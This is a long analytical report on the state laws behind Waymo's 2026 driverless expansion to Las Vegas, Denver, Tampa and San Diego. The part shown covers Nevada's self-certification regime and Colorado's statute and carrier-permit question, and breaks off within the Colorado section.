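# State rules behind Waymo's 2026 driverless expansion: Nevada, Colorado and Florida compared with California

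## The July 2026 announcement and the permissions a driverless taxi needs

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries passengers on request. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. It had roughly 4,000 cars in service in the country by May 2026, according to regulatory filings cited by Quartz. No single American licence covers such a service, and each state sets the terms on which driverless cars may use its roads. In some states a company mostly vouches for its own vehicles, while California requires permits from two separate agencies. In the summer of 2026 Waymo set out to go driverless in Las Vegas, Denver, Tampa and San Diego, which meant dealing with four state systems at once.

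### What Waymo announced on 8 July

Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026), a blog post of 8 July, that it would "soon begin driving fully autonomously, without a human specialist behind the wheel" in the four cities. (A specialist is an employee who sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over.) The first riders would be Waymo employees, and the company expected to welcome the public "soon". The post gave no dates and did not mention permits. CBT News reported that Waymo expected public riders by the end of the year.

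Some outlets reported that driverless rides had already started in Las Vegas that day. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, wrote that Waymo had started them "today", citing CNBC and a Waymo post on X. *Waymo Expanding Robotaxi Service to Four More U.S. Cities* (2026), a CNN Newsource item carried by NBC Palm Springs, also cited the company as saying that its driverless cars were now on Las Vegas streets, with the other three cities to follow.

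Waymo's blog post does not support this. It lists Las Vegas with the other three cities and describes all four in the future tense. The Denver weekly Westword interviewed Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp, and its article *No-mo drivers* also says Las Vegas would start "in the coming weeks". By contrast, Electrek's September article *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* says Las Vegas had gone fully driverless in July, with the other three cities next. However, Electrek was citing its own July story, so the September article adds little independent evidence.

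Las Vegas probably went first, in July, on the 8th or soon after. The exact day matters little, because Waymo had reserved this phase for employees and the state's taxi regulator had not yet decided whether the company could take fares. A notice from the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) left Waymo's application open to protests until 16 July. Waymo began inviting public riders on 14 September, with a few dozen cars, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*.

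### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo follows much the same routine everywhere. It first maps the streets, including lane markers, stop signs and crosswalks. Then the cars drive themselves with a specialist in the driver's seat while the company checks how the system handles local roads and weather. The cars arrived in Denver in September 2025, and Westword noted that humans were still behind the wheel ten months later. Waymo told The Colorado Sun (2026) that it had used the time to familiarise the system with the city. It had hoped to open to the Denver public early in 2026.

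After that, the specialist gets out and Waymo's employees ride as passengers. Waymo then invites members of the public in batches from the people who have signed up in its app. Finally, it lets anyone download the app and hail a car.

Dallas shows how long the later steps can take. In November 2025, Waymo said that driverless operation would begin there within weeks (*Safe, Routine, Ready*, 2025). It announced the first invited riders in February 2026 (*Ready to Ride*, 2026) and the opening to everyone on 4 August (*From the road*, 2026). By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people from its interest list.

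The cities in the July announcement moved faster. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* announced service for invited riders in all three. Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* dates the opening to Tuesday, 1 September, while Electrek dates it to the day before. Electrek also wrote that anyone could now hail a ride in the three cities, which was premature, since Waymo had said only that it would steadily let in more people. Waymo opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone on 14 October, 14 weeks after the July post, but did not open Denver to everyone then. A week later, it was still admitting Las Vegas riders gradually.

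This sequence is Waymo's own practice, and no state has written it into law. The steps that need legal permission come before the move from invited riders to everyone, which depends mainly on how fast the company wants to grow.

### The vocabulary of the statutes

State laws on driverless cars take most of their terms from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together do all the driving while switched on. Waymo's system, the Waymo Driver, consists of cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and software that plans the car's route and reacts to other traffic.

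J3016 sorts driving systems into levels. A *Level 4* system drives without human help, but only within its *operational design domain*, the places, road types, speeds and weather in which it is designed to drive. A domain might cover city streets within a mapped boundary, in any weather except snow, so a car that can cross Las Vegas with an empty driver's seat may be unable to take the same passenger on to Reno.

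A car with no human driver must also be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself if its driving system fails. This is a reasonably safe state, such as a full stop. For example, a robotaxi that loses a critical sensor might pull over to the kerb, stop and switch on its hazard lights.

The remaining two terms concern the regulators. Under *self-certification*, the company declares that its vehicle meets the legal requirements, and no regulator tests the vehicle first. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles requires manufacturers to self-certify and file a packet of documents before their cars may run on public roads (Hoodline, 2025). *Preemption* means that a higher government's law bars a lower one from making its own rules on the same matter. Under Florida's preemption clause, for example, Tampa could not require Waymo to get a city taxi licence.

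### Three questions for the law

A company that wants to run a robotaxi service has to get past three legal questions.

A driverless taxi needs permission to drive with no human in it. Traffic codes were written on the assumption that every car has a driver who holds a licence, can receive a ticket and will stop for a police officer. A state that wants driverless cars has to specify who or what takes the driver's place and what the vehicle must be able to do. Colorado and Florida grant this permission by statute, rather than by permit, to any company whose system meets the conditions in the law.

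Permission to carry the public is separate from permission to drive without a human. A Waymo car carrying only employees is, in effect, a company testing its own product, but a car that picks up strangers is passenger transport, which states regulated long before anyone automated it. Regulators of passenger service ask, for example, how a rider can get help with no driver present and whether a wheelchair user can get a ride. Showing that the car drives well doesn't answer either question.

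The company may need permission to charge for rides. In many places, charging a fare legally makes a ride a taxi service, which is subject to rules on rates, receipts and insurance.

A full driverless taxi service needs every one of these permissions, but a company can get them at different times, as Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did in Nevada. Zoox has held Nevada permits since 2025, but Fortune (2026) reported that these began with a cap of 65 vehicles and allowed free rides only. For about a year, its driverless cars carried the public around Las Vegas for free, nearly a million riders by the company's count. In July 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority amended the permit to allow up to 100 vehicles and paid rides. Zoox still could not charge, because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and so needed an exemption from several federal safety standards. The exemption came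 at the end of July, and Zoox collected its first fares on 10 August.

Waymo followed a different order in Las Vegas, where its cars went driverless in July, before the company had permission to charge fares. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved its application for paid service on 20 August, and the first public riders arrived in September. State approval for San Diego also came in August, after Waymo's 8 July announcement that it would "soon" be driverless in four cities. That announcement was only about operating without drivers. In at least two of the four cities, Waymo still lacked permissions it would need to run a commercial service.

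### What Washington decides and what the states decide

In the United States, the federal government has long regulated vehicle safety, while the states regulate drivers. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and it can order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with these standards, a practice that predates robotaxis. The states write traffic laws, issue licences, register vehicles and require insurance, and they or their cities regulate taxis.

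An automated driving system falls on both sides of this line because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job. In practice, both levels of government deal with it. According to Westword, Waymo recalled around 3,800 vehicles twice in the weeks before the announcement, first in May after one of its cars entered a flooded road, and again in June after several drove into freeway construction zones. A human would get a ticket or lose a licence for driving mistakes like these, but Waymo's were handled under federal law on defective products. CBT News reported that NHTSA had also just issued a warning about robotaxis obstructing first responders. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes to the agency.

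A recall can cover every Waymo car in the country at once, which no state agency can do. But complying with federal rules does not entitle a company to pick up passengers in Denver. Waymo told a Denver television station that the two recalls would not affect its operations there, but Colorado law still determined whether the cars could operate without a driver.

Federal policy on vehicle design changed in 2026. Funk and O'Neil (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, described regulators clearing the way for robotaxis without steering wheels and eventually without brake pedals. The first large result was the Zoox exemption, which lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles nationwide. It matters less to Waymo, whose cars keep the controls that its specialists use during testing. The exemption did not change the states' role. Funk and O'Neil wrote that Zoox could charge for rides only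 once it had state and local approval.

Congress could pass a law that preempts state rules on driverless cars. The House passed such a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but the Senate never did. A preemption law would appeal to companies because it would replace dozens of state rulebooks with a single national one. States would lose the power to set their own conditions or to suspend a service that was going badly.

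Two 2026 bills are relevant, though neither very directly. The Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act would keep vehicle safety regulations consistent across all states. *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations endorsed it in August. Judging by that purpose, the bill concerns how vehicles are built and equipped, where federal standards already dominate. It seems unlikely to affect a state's power to license a taxi service.

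The larger bill is the BUILD America 250 Act, which would renew federal highway and transit programmes for five years at a cost of $580 billion. Its sponsors, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House transportation committee, introduced it in May, according to an analysis by the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). Congress has to renew these programmes periodically, which makes the bill a natural place to attach a preemption clause. In July the chairman put off a floor vote until after the August recess, although the existing programmes were due to expire on 30 September, as Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves*. On 18 November Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the bill but were getting little encouragement from the party's incoming leader on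 transportation.

As of early December 2026, no new federal statute appears to have removed the states' authority over driverless operation or taxi licensing. Waymo's four launches all went ahead under the existing split between federal and state responsibilities. The table below lists the date of each launch and the agencies involved. NHTSA's role is the same in all four cities.

| City | Driverless start (employees first) | Public opening | State and local agencies |
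|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | July 2026, on or soon after the 8th | 14 September 2026, invited riders | Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (driverless operation); Nevada Transportation Authority (paid rides); Clark County Department of Aviation (airport trips) |
| Denver | Between 8 July and 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026, invited riders | Colorado Public Utilities Commission (passenger carriers) |
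| Tampa | Between 8 July and 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026, invited riders; 14 October, everyone | Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles (registration) |
| San Diego | Between 8 July and 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026, invited riders; 14 October, everyone | California Department of Motor Vehicles (driverless operation); California Public Utilities Commission (passenger service and fares) |

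## Nevada, 2011 to 2019: driverless operation on the company's own certificate

Nevada allows a car to drive with nobody in it once a company has certified that the car meets a short list of statutory conditions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) checks the paperwork but doesn't test the car. The DMV's first rules, in 2012, were stricter. A company had to demonstrate its technology to officials and prove that its cars had already driven themselves for 10,000 miles. In 2017 the legislature took away the DMV's power to set such conditions.

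### From the 2011 statute to Assembly Bill 69

Assembly Bill 511 of 2011 made Nevada the first state to legalise autonomous vehicles. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had lobbied for it. The law left nearly all the detail to the DMV, which had to write rules on insurance, testing, where tests could take place and "minimum safety standards". The DMV also had to create a driver's licence endorsement for people who would use the cars without actively driving them.

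The Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) took effect on 1 March 2012 and gave the agency considerable control over testing. An applicant's cars had to have driven the required 10,000 miles in varied weather, on various types of road and at different times of day. The applicant also had to name the places where it wanted to test, and the DMV decided whether the cars were capable of operating there. Two people had to be in the car during a test unless the DMV agreed otherwise, one of them within reach of the steering wheel, throttle and brakes. The applicant had to post a bond of $1 million for up to five cars, rising to $3 million for more than ten. The DMV could suspend the licence if it had reasonable cause to think a model unsafe.

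The 2012 rules already allowed for empty cars. An operator could run a registered car without being in it if the car's certificate of compliance confirmed that it could work that way. Because nobody could take over after a failure, the car had to be able to "safely move out of traffic and come to a stop". The DMV put off this part of the programme because the public could not yet buy such a car. It still listed driverless taxis among the possible benefits, adding that they would not eliminate drivers.

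Twelve people attended the public hearing on these rules in February 2012, and seven of them testified. Google, carmakers' associations and insurers such as State Farm sent written comments. Some carmakers wanted an exemption because their vehicles already had to meet federal safety standards. The DMV refused because there were no federal standards for autonomous vehicles. Some companies wanted the rules to include detailed test procedures like their own. The DMV conceded that it lacked the expertise to write technical standards, even though the law required it to set minimum ones. The mileage rule and the demonstrations look like an attempt to get some assurance without technical standards.

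The police and insurers asked for a recorder that would store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash. Carmakers objected that it would conflict with federal rules on crash recorders, but the DMV kept the requirement. Carmakers also asked for protection from liability when someone else converted one of their vehicles, and the DMV left that question to the courts.

Nevada issued its first test licence to Google in May 2012, and no state had issued one before, according to Insurance Journal's *Nevada Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Test License to Google* (2012). Before that, Google had given demonstration drives in Carson City and on the Las Vegas Strip, and a DMV committee had reviewed its safety plans, staff training, system functions and accident reporting.

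In 2013 legislators wrote more of the detail into the statute. They gave carmakers the protection from liability that the DMV had declined to provide, and required $5 million of insurance or other security before a company could begin testing. Several other requirements made little sense for a car with no operator. During tests, a human operator had to monitor the car from a seat within reach of the controls. The car needed a switch to turn the system on and off, a visual indicator that the system was running, and an alert for when the operator had to take over.

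The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) rewrote the statute with such cars in mind. The Assembly's Committee on Transportation sponsored the bill, and its text doesn't show which companies asked for it, but most of its changes to the driving rules favoured the industry. It allowed fully autonomous vehicles (Level 4 and above) to run with no human aboard. It removed the licence endorsement and the DMV's duty to set minimum safety standards and confine tests to particular areas. It also made registration easier: a car no longer had to meet every applicable federal standard, only to carry its manufacturer's label certifying that it did. Companies that charge for rides now needed a separate permit, which the bill created.

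Assembly Bill 69 took effect in 2017, as soon as the governor approved it. The legislature has not amended its driving provisions since, so they still applied when Waymo went driverless in 2026. The DMV's matching rules followed on 30 August 2018, and the current edition dates from August 2019.

### What the car must be able to do

The current statute is *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS). NRS 482A.070(1) still generally requires a human operator to sit within reach of the controls and be able to take over immediately. Subsection 2 exempts a fully autonomous vehicle with its driving system engaged, whether the company is testing or operating it. The only requirement is that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition, under NRS 482A.080(2)(b).

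Whether a car may legally operate without a driver depends on what it does when something breaks. The standard of a "reasonably safe state" is loose, and the statute doesn't specify where the car may stop. The 2012 rules required an unattended car to get out of traffic. Under the present wording, a robotaxi that fails in the middle lane of the Strip and stays there with its hazard lights on would arguably meet the standard. The standard also doesn't cover how well the car drives when nothing has failed. The statute sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate and requires no comparison with human drivers.

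NRS 482A.080(2) is awkwardly drafted on this point. Its opening words, ahead of paragraph (b), require a car tested or operated "with a human operator" to be capable of obeying the traffic laws. The exception for driverless cars incorporates only paragraph (b), which requires a car to be capable of failing safely. Read literally, the statute does not require a driverless car to be capable of obeying the traffic laws.

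The legislature is unlikely to have meant this, and the slip probably has little practical effect. An empty car still has to obey traffic law. On its application form for testing, the DMV also requires the company to certify that every vehicle on its list can do so, with or without an operator. But a company could argue against that requirement, because the DMV may not add to the requirements in the statute.

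NRS 482A.200 prohibits interpreting traffic laws that assume a human driver as requiring one in a fully autonomous vehicle that is driving itself. The driving system counts as performing the physical acts that the law would otherwise require of a driver. For example, if a driver must signal before turning, the system can do so by switching on the indicator. The section excludes acts that cannot apply to a machine, such as fastening the driver's seat belt.

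Assembly Bill 69 also changed the traffic code's definition of a driver, so that a passenger who starts a trip in a fully autonomous vehicle doesn't become its driver unless the passenger owns the vehicle. This fits poorly with a DMV rule from 2012, under which whoever engages the system is still the car's "operator", even if that person isn't in the car.

### Two routes through the DMV

The DMV's rules are in *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Administrative Code (NAC), which has the same number as the statute. NAC 482A.104 separates testing from operation, and NAC 482A.110 covers applications for a testing certificate. Both testing and operation are open to cars with no human aboard. The table combines these rules with the DMV's current practice.

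| | Testing | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the company certifies | The listed vehicles, or their driving system, meet NRS 482A.070 and .080 | The same, for each make, model and year |
| What the DMV issues | A testing certificate and red test plates | A certificate of compliance for operation, then ordinary registration |
| Special fees | $100, plus $20.50 for each new vehicle | None |
| Insurance | $5 million of cover or security, plus the ordinary minimum | The ordinary minimum |

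On both routes the company vouches for its own car. For operation, the DMV accepts a certificate from the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of the driving system or a private certification facility licensed by the DMV. Waymo, as a developer, can certify a car that another company built. No company has to use a certification facility, and the DMV requires little of anyone who wants to open one. The applicant pays $300, posts a $500,000 bond and certifies that it has the necessary expertise, which in 2012 it had to prove.

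The rules use the term *certificate of compliance* for the document that the company submits, and the DMV also uses it for the one it sends back. According to the Nevada DMV's February 2026 presentation, *Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV reviews the company's self-certification packet and, if everything is in order, issues its own certificate. The company makes the technical claim, and the DMV's certificate confirms little more than that the paperwork was complete.

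The Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024) requires little evidence. The company lists its vehicles by year, make and identification number, and its principal agent initials a series of statements. For a car with no operator, the agent affirms that the car can achieve a minimal risk condition, then signs the form under penalty of perjury. The form has no space for test results, a map or a description of the operational design domain.

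DMV staff check the insurance, collect the fee and ask for corrections if something is missing. The form gives a processing time of 7 to 10 business days. Tesla applied on 3 September 2025, and the DMV sent out the certificate and plates on 12 September, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Tesla gets green light to test autopilot in Nevada*. Nobody at the DMV had to see the car drive. The agency said in its February presentation that it "does not test or certify vehicles prior to testing".

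The DMV can do little to tighten the process, because under NRS 482A.100 its rules may not impose "additional requirements" on the testing or operation of autonomous vehicles. It could not, for example, bring back the 10,000-mile requirement or require a demonstration that a car can handle a flooded underpass. It may require a certificate of compliance and license certification facilities, and it may make rules on plates, registration and the training of human drivers. Any new rule takes at least 180 days to come into effect.

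Only the legislature could restore those powers, and its next regular session opens in February 2027. The state's advisory committee on traffic safety has set up a working group on the autonomous vehicle programme. The group first met in January 2026 and wants to clarify the responsibilities of agencies and companies.

Self-certification has some merit. In 2012 the DMV admitted that it could not write technical standards, so its approval might have reassured the public more than it should. A company that lies on the form also risks prosecution. But perjury is a weak check on a claim as vague as "reasonably safe state", because an honest engineer could sign the form for a mediocre system.

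### Insurance at each stage

The required insurance falls when a car moves from testing to operation, then rises when it carries paying passengers. For testing, a company must provide $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or a cash deposit, regardless of how many cars it tests. For operation, it needs only the minimum for any car registered in Nevada, which is $25,000 for injury to one person, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash and $20,000 for property damage. A company that charges for rides must have at least $1.5 million of coverage per crash. Under Assembly Bill 69, this amount applies from the moment the company accepts a ride request until the last passenger gets out.

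If a driverless car ran a red light and hit another vehicle, leaving the other driver with $300,000 in medical bills and $30,000 in vehicle damage, the testing cover would pay for everything. Under the ordinary minimum, the insurer would pay only $25,000 for the injury and $20,000 for the damage, leaving $285,000 unpaid. If the car was carrying a paying passenger, or on its way to pick one up, the $1.5 million would again cover the full amount.

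The company could still be liable for the $285,000. Waymo could easily pay it, but a small company might not be able to, and the injured driver would then bear the loss. The low minimum makes more sense for a private owner, who might reasonably insure a self-driving family car like any other, than for a commercial fleet, whose cars return to the ordinary minimum whenever they drive between rides.

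### Waymo's certificates

Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have published when Waymo received its testing certificate or its certificate of compliance for operation. Google's 2012 licence does not establish either date, because it was valid for only a year unless Google renewed it, and the DMV has since replaced the rules under which it was issued.

Future Transport News' *Waymo to launch in Las Vegas, Detroit and San Diego* reported that Waymo had tested in Las Vegas over several years before it announced the service in November 2025. But *Waymo san diego las vegas detroit robotaxi launch*, a news report from the time of the announcement carried by techyes, indicated that Waymo still needed testing approval from the DMV. Perhaps an earlier certificate had lapsed, or humans had driven the cars on some of the earlier visits. An undated Secret Las Vegas article from before the launch described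 Waymo cars on the Strip and the I-15 freeway with specialists aboard, and listed the certificate of compliance for operation among the approvals Waymo still needed.

Waymo must have held at least one of the two certificates by July 2026, when its cars began driving with nobody behind the wheel. It almost certainly needed the operation certificate by 14 September, when it took its first public riders, because test plates are valid only for testing and a company with a fare permit may not send a passenger a car that does not comply with chapter 482A.

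The employee rides in between could have taken place under either certificate, because the exception in NRS 482A.070(2) covers both testing and operation, and Waymo normally carries its own staff when it tests a new city. The testing certificate seems slightly more likely. *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) includes footage from 5 September of a Waymo with a safety driver and a special plate for autonomous cars, so some of the fleet was probably still running under the testing certificate two months after the driverless start. Because that car had a safety driver, it is only weak evidence about the driverless cars. A company can also get its operating certificate well before it may charge fares, as Tesla did, according to EVMagz.

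The answer affects Waymo's duties to the state that summer. If it was operating on a testing certificate, it had to maintain the $5 million of cover and report certain crashes to the DMV. Neither duty applied to cars running on a certificate for operation.

Waymo will have to go back to the DMV as its fleet changes, because a certificate for operation covers only the makes, models and years in the company's packet. Herger reported that the Las Vegas service opened mainly with Ojais, vans built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. A certificate for Waymo's older Jaguars would not have covered them. In July Waymo began driving the Hyundai Ioniq 5 autonomously with specialists aboard. That model will need its own certification packet before it can join the Las Vegas service.

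## Colorado, 2017 to 2026: a short statute and the question of a carrier permit

A company whose driving system can obey the traffic laws may put empty cars on Colorado's roads without applying to or notifying any agency, whereas Nevada requires a certificate. Carrying passengers for money is a separate matter, because the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) licenses taxis, limousines and ride-hailing companies. In March 2026 the PUC was reported to be planning to license Waymo too. It does not appear to have published a permit, although Waymo opened a paid service in Denver on 1 September.

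### Senate Bill 17-213

The governor approved the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017) on 1 June 2017, and it took effect that August. The act is less than four pages long. CPR News' *Lawmakers Put ‘Light Touch’ On Regulations* (2017) reported that it was the first bill to regulate self-driving cars statewide and that it had support from both parties, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2017) shows that 13 senators voted against it and 22 in favour.

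At the start of the act, legislators reasoned that automated driving could cut road deaths by up to 90%, because human error contributes to most crashes. More than 600 people had died on Colorado's roads in 2016. The estimate was more a hope than a finding, since no driverless taxi service in 2017 had a record that anyone could check. Computers don't drink or text, but they can make other mistakes.

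Only Level 4 and Level 5 systems count as automated driving systems under the act. Level 5 systems can drive anywhere a human could. Cars at lower levels, with a human driver aboard, were already legal, so the legislature did not address them.

The permission is a single sentence, now section 42-4-242(1) of the Colorado Revised Statutes. It allows a person to use an automated driving system if the system is "capable of complying with every state and federal law that ..." to whatever it is doing. The sentence has not changed since it was enacted. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026), a bill about driverless trucks, reprinted the sentence as existing law and would have amended it, but the governor vetoed the bill.

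Subsection 2 exempts driving systems from rules that by their nature regulate a human driver, such as the requirement to hold a driver's licence. Rules about "the physical driving of a vehicle" still apply, so a robotaxi has to keep to the speed limit and stop at red lights.

A companion provision, section 42-4-110(6), bars state agencies and local governments from setting standards for driving systems that differ from those for human drivers. It limits Denver and also the Colorado Department of Transportation (CDOT), which could not introduce a version of Nevada's old 10,000-mile rule unless human drivers had to meet it as well.

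Unlike Nevada's statute, the Colorado act does not mention a minimal risk condition. It probably requires one indirectly, because it takes its definition from J3016, under which a Level 4 system must handle its own failures without human help. The traffic code's ordinary rules on stopping and obstruction also apply. But a lawyer arguing that a stalled robotaxi had broken Colorado law would have less explicit law to cite than in Nevada, where the requirement is written down.

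### Who decides whether a system is capable

If a system cannot yet obey every applicable law, the act bars anyone from testing it without approval from both the Colorado State Patrol and CDOT. Testing without approval is a class B traffic infraction, which is a minor offence. A State Patrol officer who has probable cause to believe that a vehicle was used this way may impound or immobilise it. The company can get the vehicle back by obtaining approval, or by signing an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that it will not use the system in Colorado without approval.

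Everything therefore depends on whether the system is capable, but the act does not assign that decision to anyone, so in practice the company makes it. In Nevada, an agent of the company must at least sign a form under penalty of perjury before testing starts, while in Colorado the only affidavit comes after an officer has seized the car.

The State Patrol could in theory disagree with a company's judgment and use its power to impound, but it would have to show that the system is not "capable of complying", which is hard to do. A human driver who runs one red light is still capable of stopping at red lights. Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones is a harder case because the same fault affected the whole fleet. The statute doesn't specify whether such a fault makes a system incapable of obeying the law on work zones or means only that it sometimes fails to, and no Colorado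 agency appears to have raised the question publicly.

Another gap in the drafting is that the approval requirement and the power to impound cover only testing an incapable system, not running one as a business. A company that ran such a system commercially would still fall outside the permission in subsection 1, so it could hardly claim to be acting legally.

A three-member state task force, with members from transport and public safety, reviewed applications for vehicles that could not yet follow every traffic law. In 2021 it supported a self-driving shuttle in Golden, a small city west of Denver, run by the French company EasyMile. GovTech's *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*, a Denver Post story from late 2025, reports that the shuttles seldom exceeded 10 mph, stalled at roundabouts, struggled on hills and had several collisions. Golden ended the project in 2022,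 after less than a year. State approval evidently did not guarantee that a vehicle would work well, though the consequences were modest for a slow shuttle on a fixed route.

CDOT's director, Shoshana Lew, acknowledged to the Denver Post that the task force's role was only advisory. The act doesn't mention a task force, and it requires approval only for systems that cannot comply. Some accounts have overstated the task force's power. TSS Colorado's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation* (2025), for example, says that the task force must approve any autonomous vehicle that a company wants to test in the state.

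### No permit, no mileage, no map

A company with a capable system needs no state permit to drive without a human. It does not have to log test miles first, and the act sets no special insurance amount, so a driverless car needs only the insurance required of other cars in the same use. CDOT must report to a legislative committee each year on the testing of driving systems in Colorado, but the act doesn't require companies with capable systems to tell CDOT anything.

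No agency approves the service area either. Waymo drew the boundaries itself and can expand them as demand and its own safety goals allow, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Chris Bonelli, Waymo's product communications manager, said that autonomous vehicles were technically already allowed throughout Colorado, which is correct under the text of the act.

In the same article, State Patrol spokesperson Sherri Mendez said that Waymo "only has an agreement to operate in the city of Denver". This is puzzling because the act does not provide for agreements of this kind with a company whose system can obey the law. Waymo may have gone through the approval process early in testing, which would suggest that somebody then regarded the system as not yet fully capable. Or the agreement may be an informal understanding about where Waymo would start, in which case it is hard to see how the State Patrol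 could enforce it. Neither side appears to have published the agreement.

Local officials had noticed the lack of supervision well before the launch. Kevin Bommer, director of the Colorado Municipal League, which represents cities and towns, told the Denver Post that the 2017 law amounted to "blanket approval". If a member asked whom to contact at the state about driverless cars, Bommer said, "I wouldn't know where to send them." The Post found that Denver's transport officials did not know where Waymo kept its cars. City and state authorities could not say whether robotaxis would have special licences or whether the company would share riders' data.

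Lew defended the arrangement as appropriate until self-driving vehicles were better established, because the cars were "operating in a fairly controlled environment". Lew said the PUC and other agencies would eventually work together on oversight. Lew's description of the environment was fair when there were a dozen cars with specialists at the wheel. It became less convincing as the specialists left the cars, because the 2017 act does not require more supervision once they are gone.

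### Denver, September 2025 to September 2026

Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025) reported that Waymo's first cars in the city were about a dozen Jaguars and Zeekr vans with human drivers. They spent the autumn mapping streets. In early December, Waymo had still not set a date for the cars to drive themselves with a specialist aboard, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025). The company was also meeting local groups, including the Colorado Center for the Blind and the motorists' association AAA Colorado.

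The fleet still had only about a dozen cars in March 2026 but grew over the summer, when many Ojai vans arrived. By 7 August, Waymo was running driverless cars with employees as passengers, according to Krystal 93's *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver* (2026), a report by the Denver station 9NEWS. Later that month, the Colorado Sun wrote that dozens of Ojais had been carrying employees for more than a month, often driving empty between trips. Driverless operation in Denver therefore probably began in July, within a few weeks of Waymo's 8 July announcement.

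Waymo alone decided when to move from one stage to the next. Bonelli said the company had to meet "stringent internal safety and rider quality statistics" before opening to the public, but Waymo did not have to show them to anyone in Colorado.

The public service began on Tuesday, 1 September. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reported that "dozens" of cars would cover 60 square miles, up from the roughly 50 square miles that Bonelli had described two weeks earlier. Waymo did not give an exact number of cars, but it plans to have hundreds in Colorado eventually. The area includes downtown, Capitol Hill, Cherry Creek and the three big sports venues. Prentzel describes this as most of Denver, which is true only if the airport is excluded, since it takes up roughly a third of the city's area of about 155 square miles.

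Waymo does not serve the airport yet. It will first need a permit from the airport and must register there as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do. It was in talks with the airport when the Denver service opened.

Tens of thousands of people had signed up to ride by then. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) also cites a Colorado Polling Institute poll of voters who had never ridden in a self-driving taxi, in which 58% said they were unlikely to try one and 32% said they were likely to.

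Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Diego and Tampa in October, but not in Denver. It may have done so there since. According to a photo caption in KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026), published on 6 December, the taxis became available to the Denver public "this month". But the caption could equally date from September, when the first invited riders got in, and the station may have reused the picture.

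### The carrier permit

The best account of the PUC's plans is second-hand. Hoodline's *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Denver Post report from March, says the PUC would license Waymo, require insurance and set other safety conditions once paid service began. PUC spokeswoman Megan Castle told the Post the commission would step in formally after Waymo started carrying passengers.

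There appears to be no public record of what happened next. The PUC has published many documents on passenger carriers, but none establishes what type of permit Waymo holds, when it applied, or when and on what conditions the PUC granted the permit. The amount of insurance is also unclear. Waymo has probably obtained a permit, since it openly offers paid rides in the state capital and the PUC had said it would license the company, but this inference is not very secure.

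Colorado's rules make it likely that Waymo needs some kind of permit. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Code of Colorado Regulations 4 CCR 723-6* defines a common carrier as practically anyone who provides transport by motor vehicle within the state, then excludes several groups that have their own permits or are exempt. A company outside those groups is a common carrier by default, apparently even if its vehicles have no driver.

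Three of the special categories are worth considering:

- **Transportation network company.** This is the category for Uber and Lyft, which use an app to connect riders with drivers. Waymo has the app but no drivers, so the fit is poor.
- **Large-market taxicab service.** This looks closer to what Waymo does in Denver. Counsel Stack's *Colorado Statutes § 40-10.1-702* (2026) shows that since 2019 nobody may operate such a service, or even offer to, without first getting a permit from the PUC.
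- **Luxury limousine.** This would probably suit Waymo best commercially. Guidance from the Colorado Public Utilities Commission explains that such permits cover the whole state and that the PUC does not regulate the rates, which would leave Waymo free to raise its fares at busy times. Whether a Waymo counts as a limousine is less obvious.

The latest available list of limousine permits, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Carriers With Permits* (2025), dates from June 2025. Waymo came to Denver after that, so the list can't show whether the company has since obtained one.

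If Waymo runs a large-market taxicab service, the law required it to have the permit before the first paid ride. Castle's remark, at least as Hoodline summarised it, suggests the PUC would get involved only afterwards. Either the summary was imprecise or the PUC had a different category in mind.

The employee rides in July and August probably did not need a permit. Waymo already pays its employees to work for it, and it would be odd to treat an internal test as a taxi ride. The PUC's stated plan to step in when paid service began also suggests that these rides did not need one. But the PUC's rules define compensation very broadly, as "any money, property, service, or thing of value" that a carrier charges or receives, directly or indirectly. Employees' feedback could arguably count as payment under that definition, and there is no published ruling on the question.

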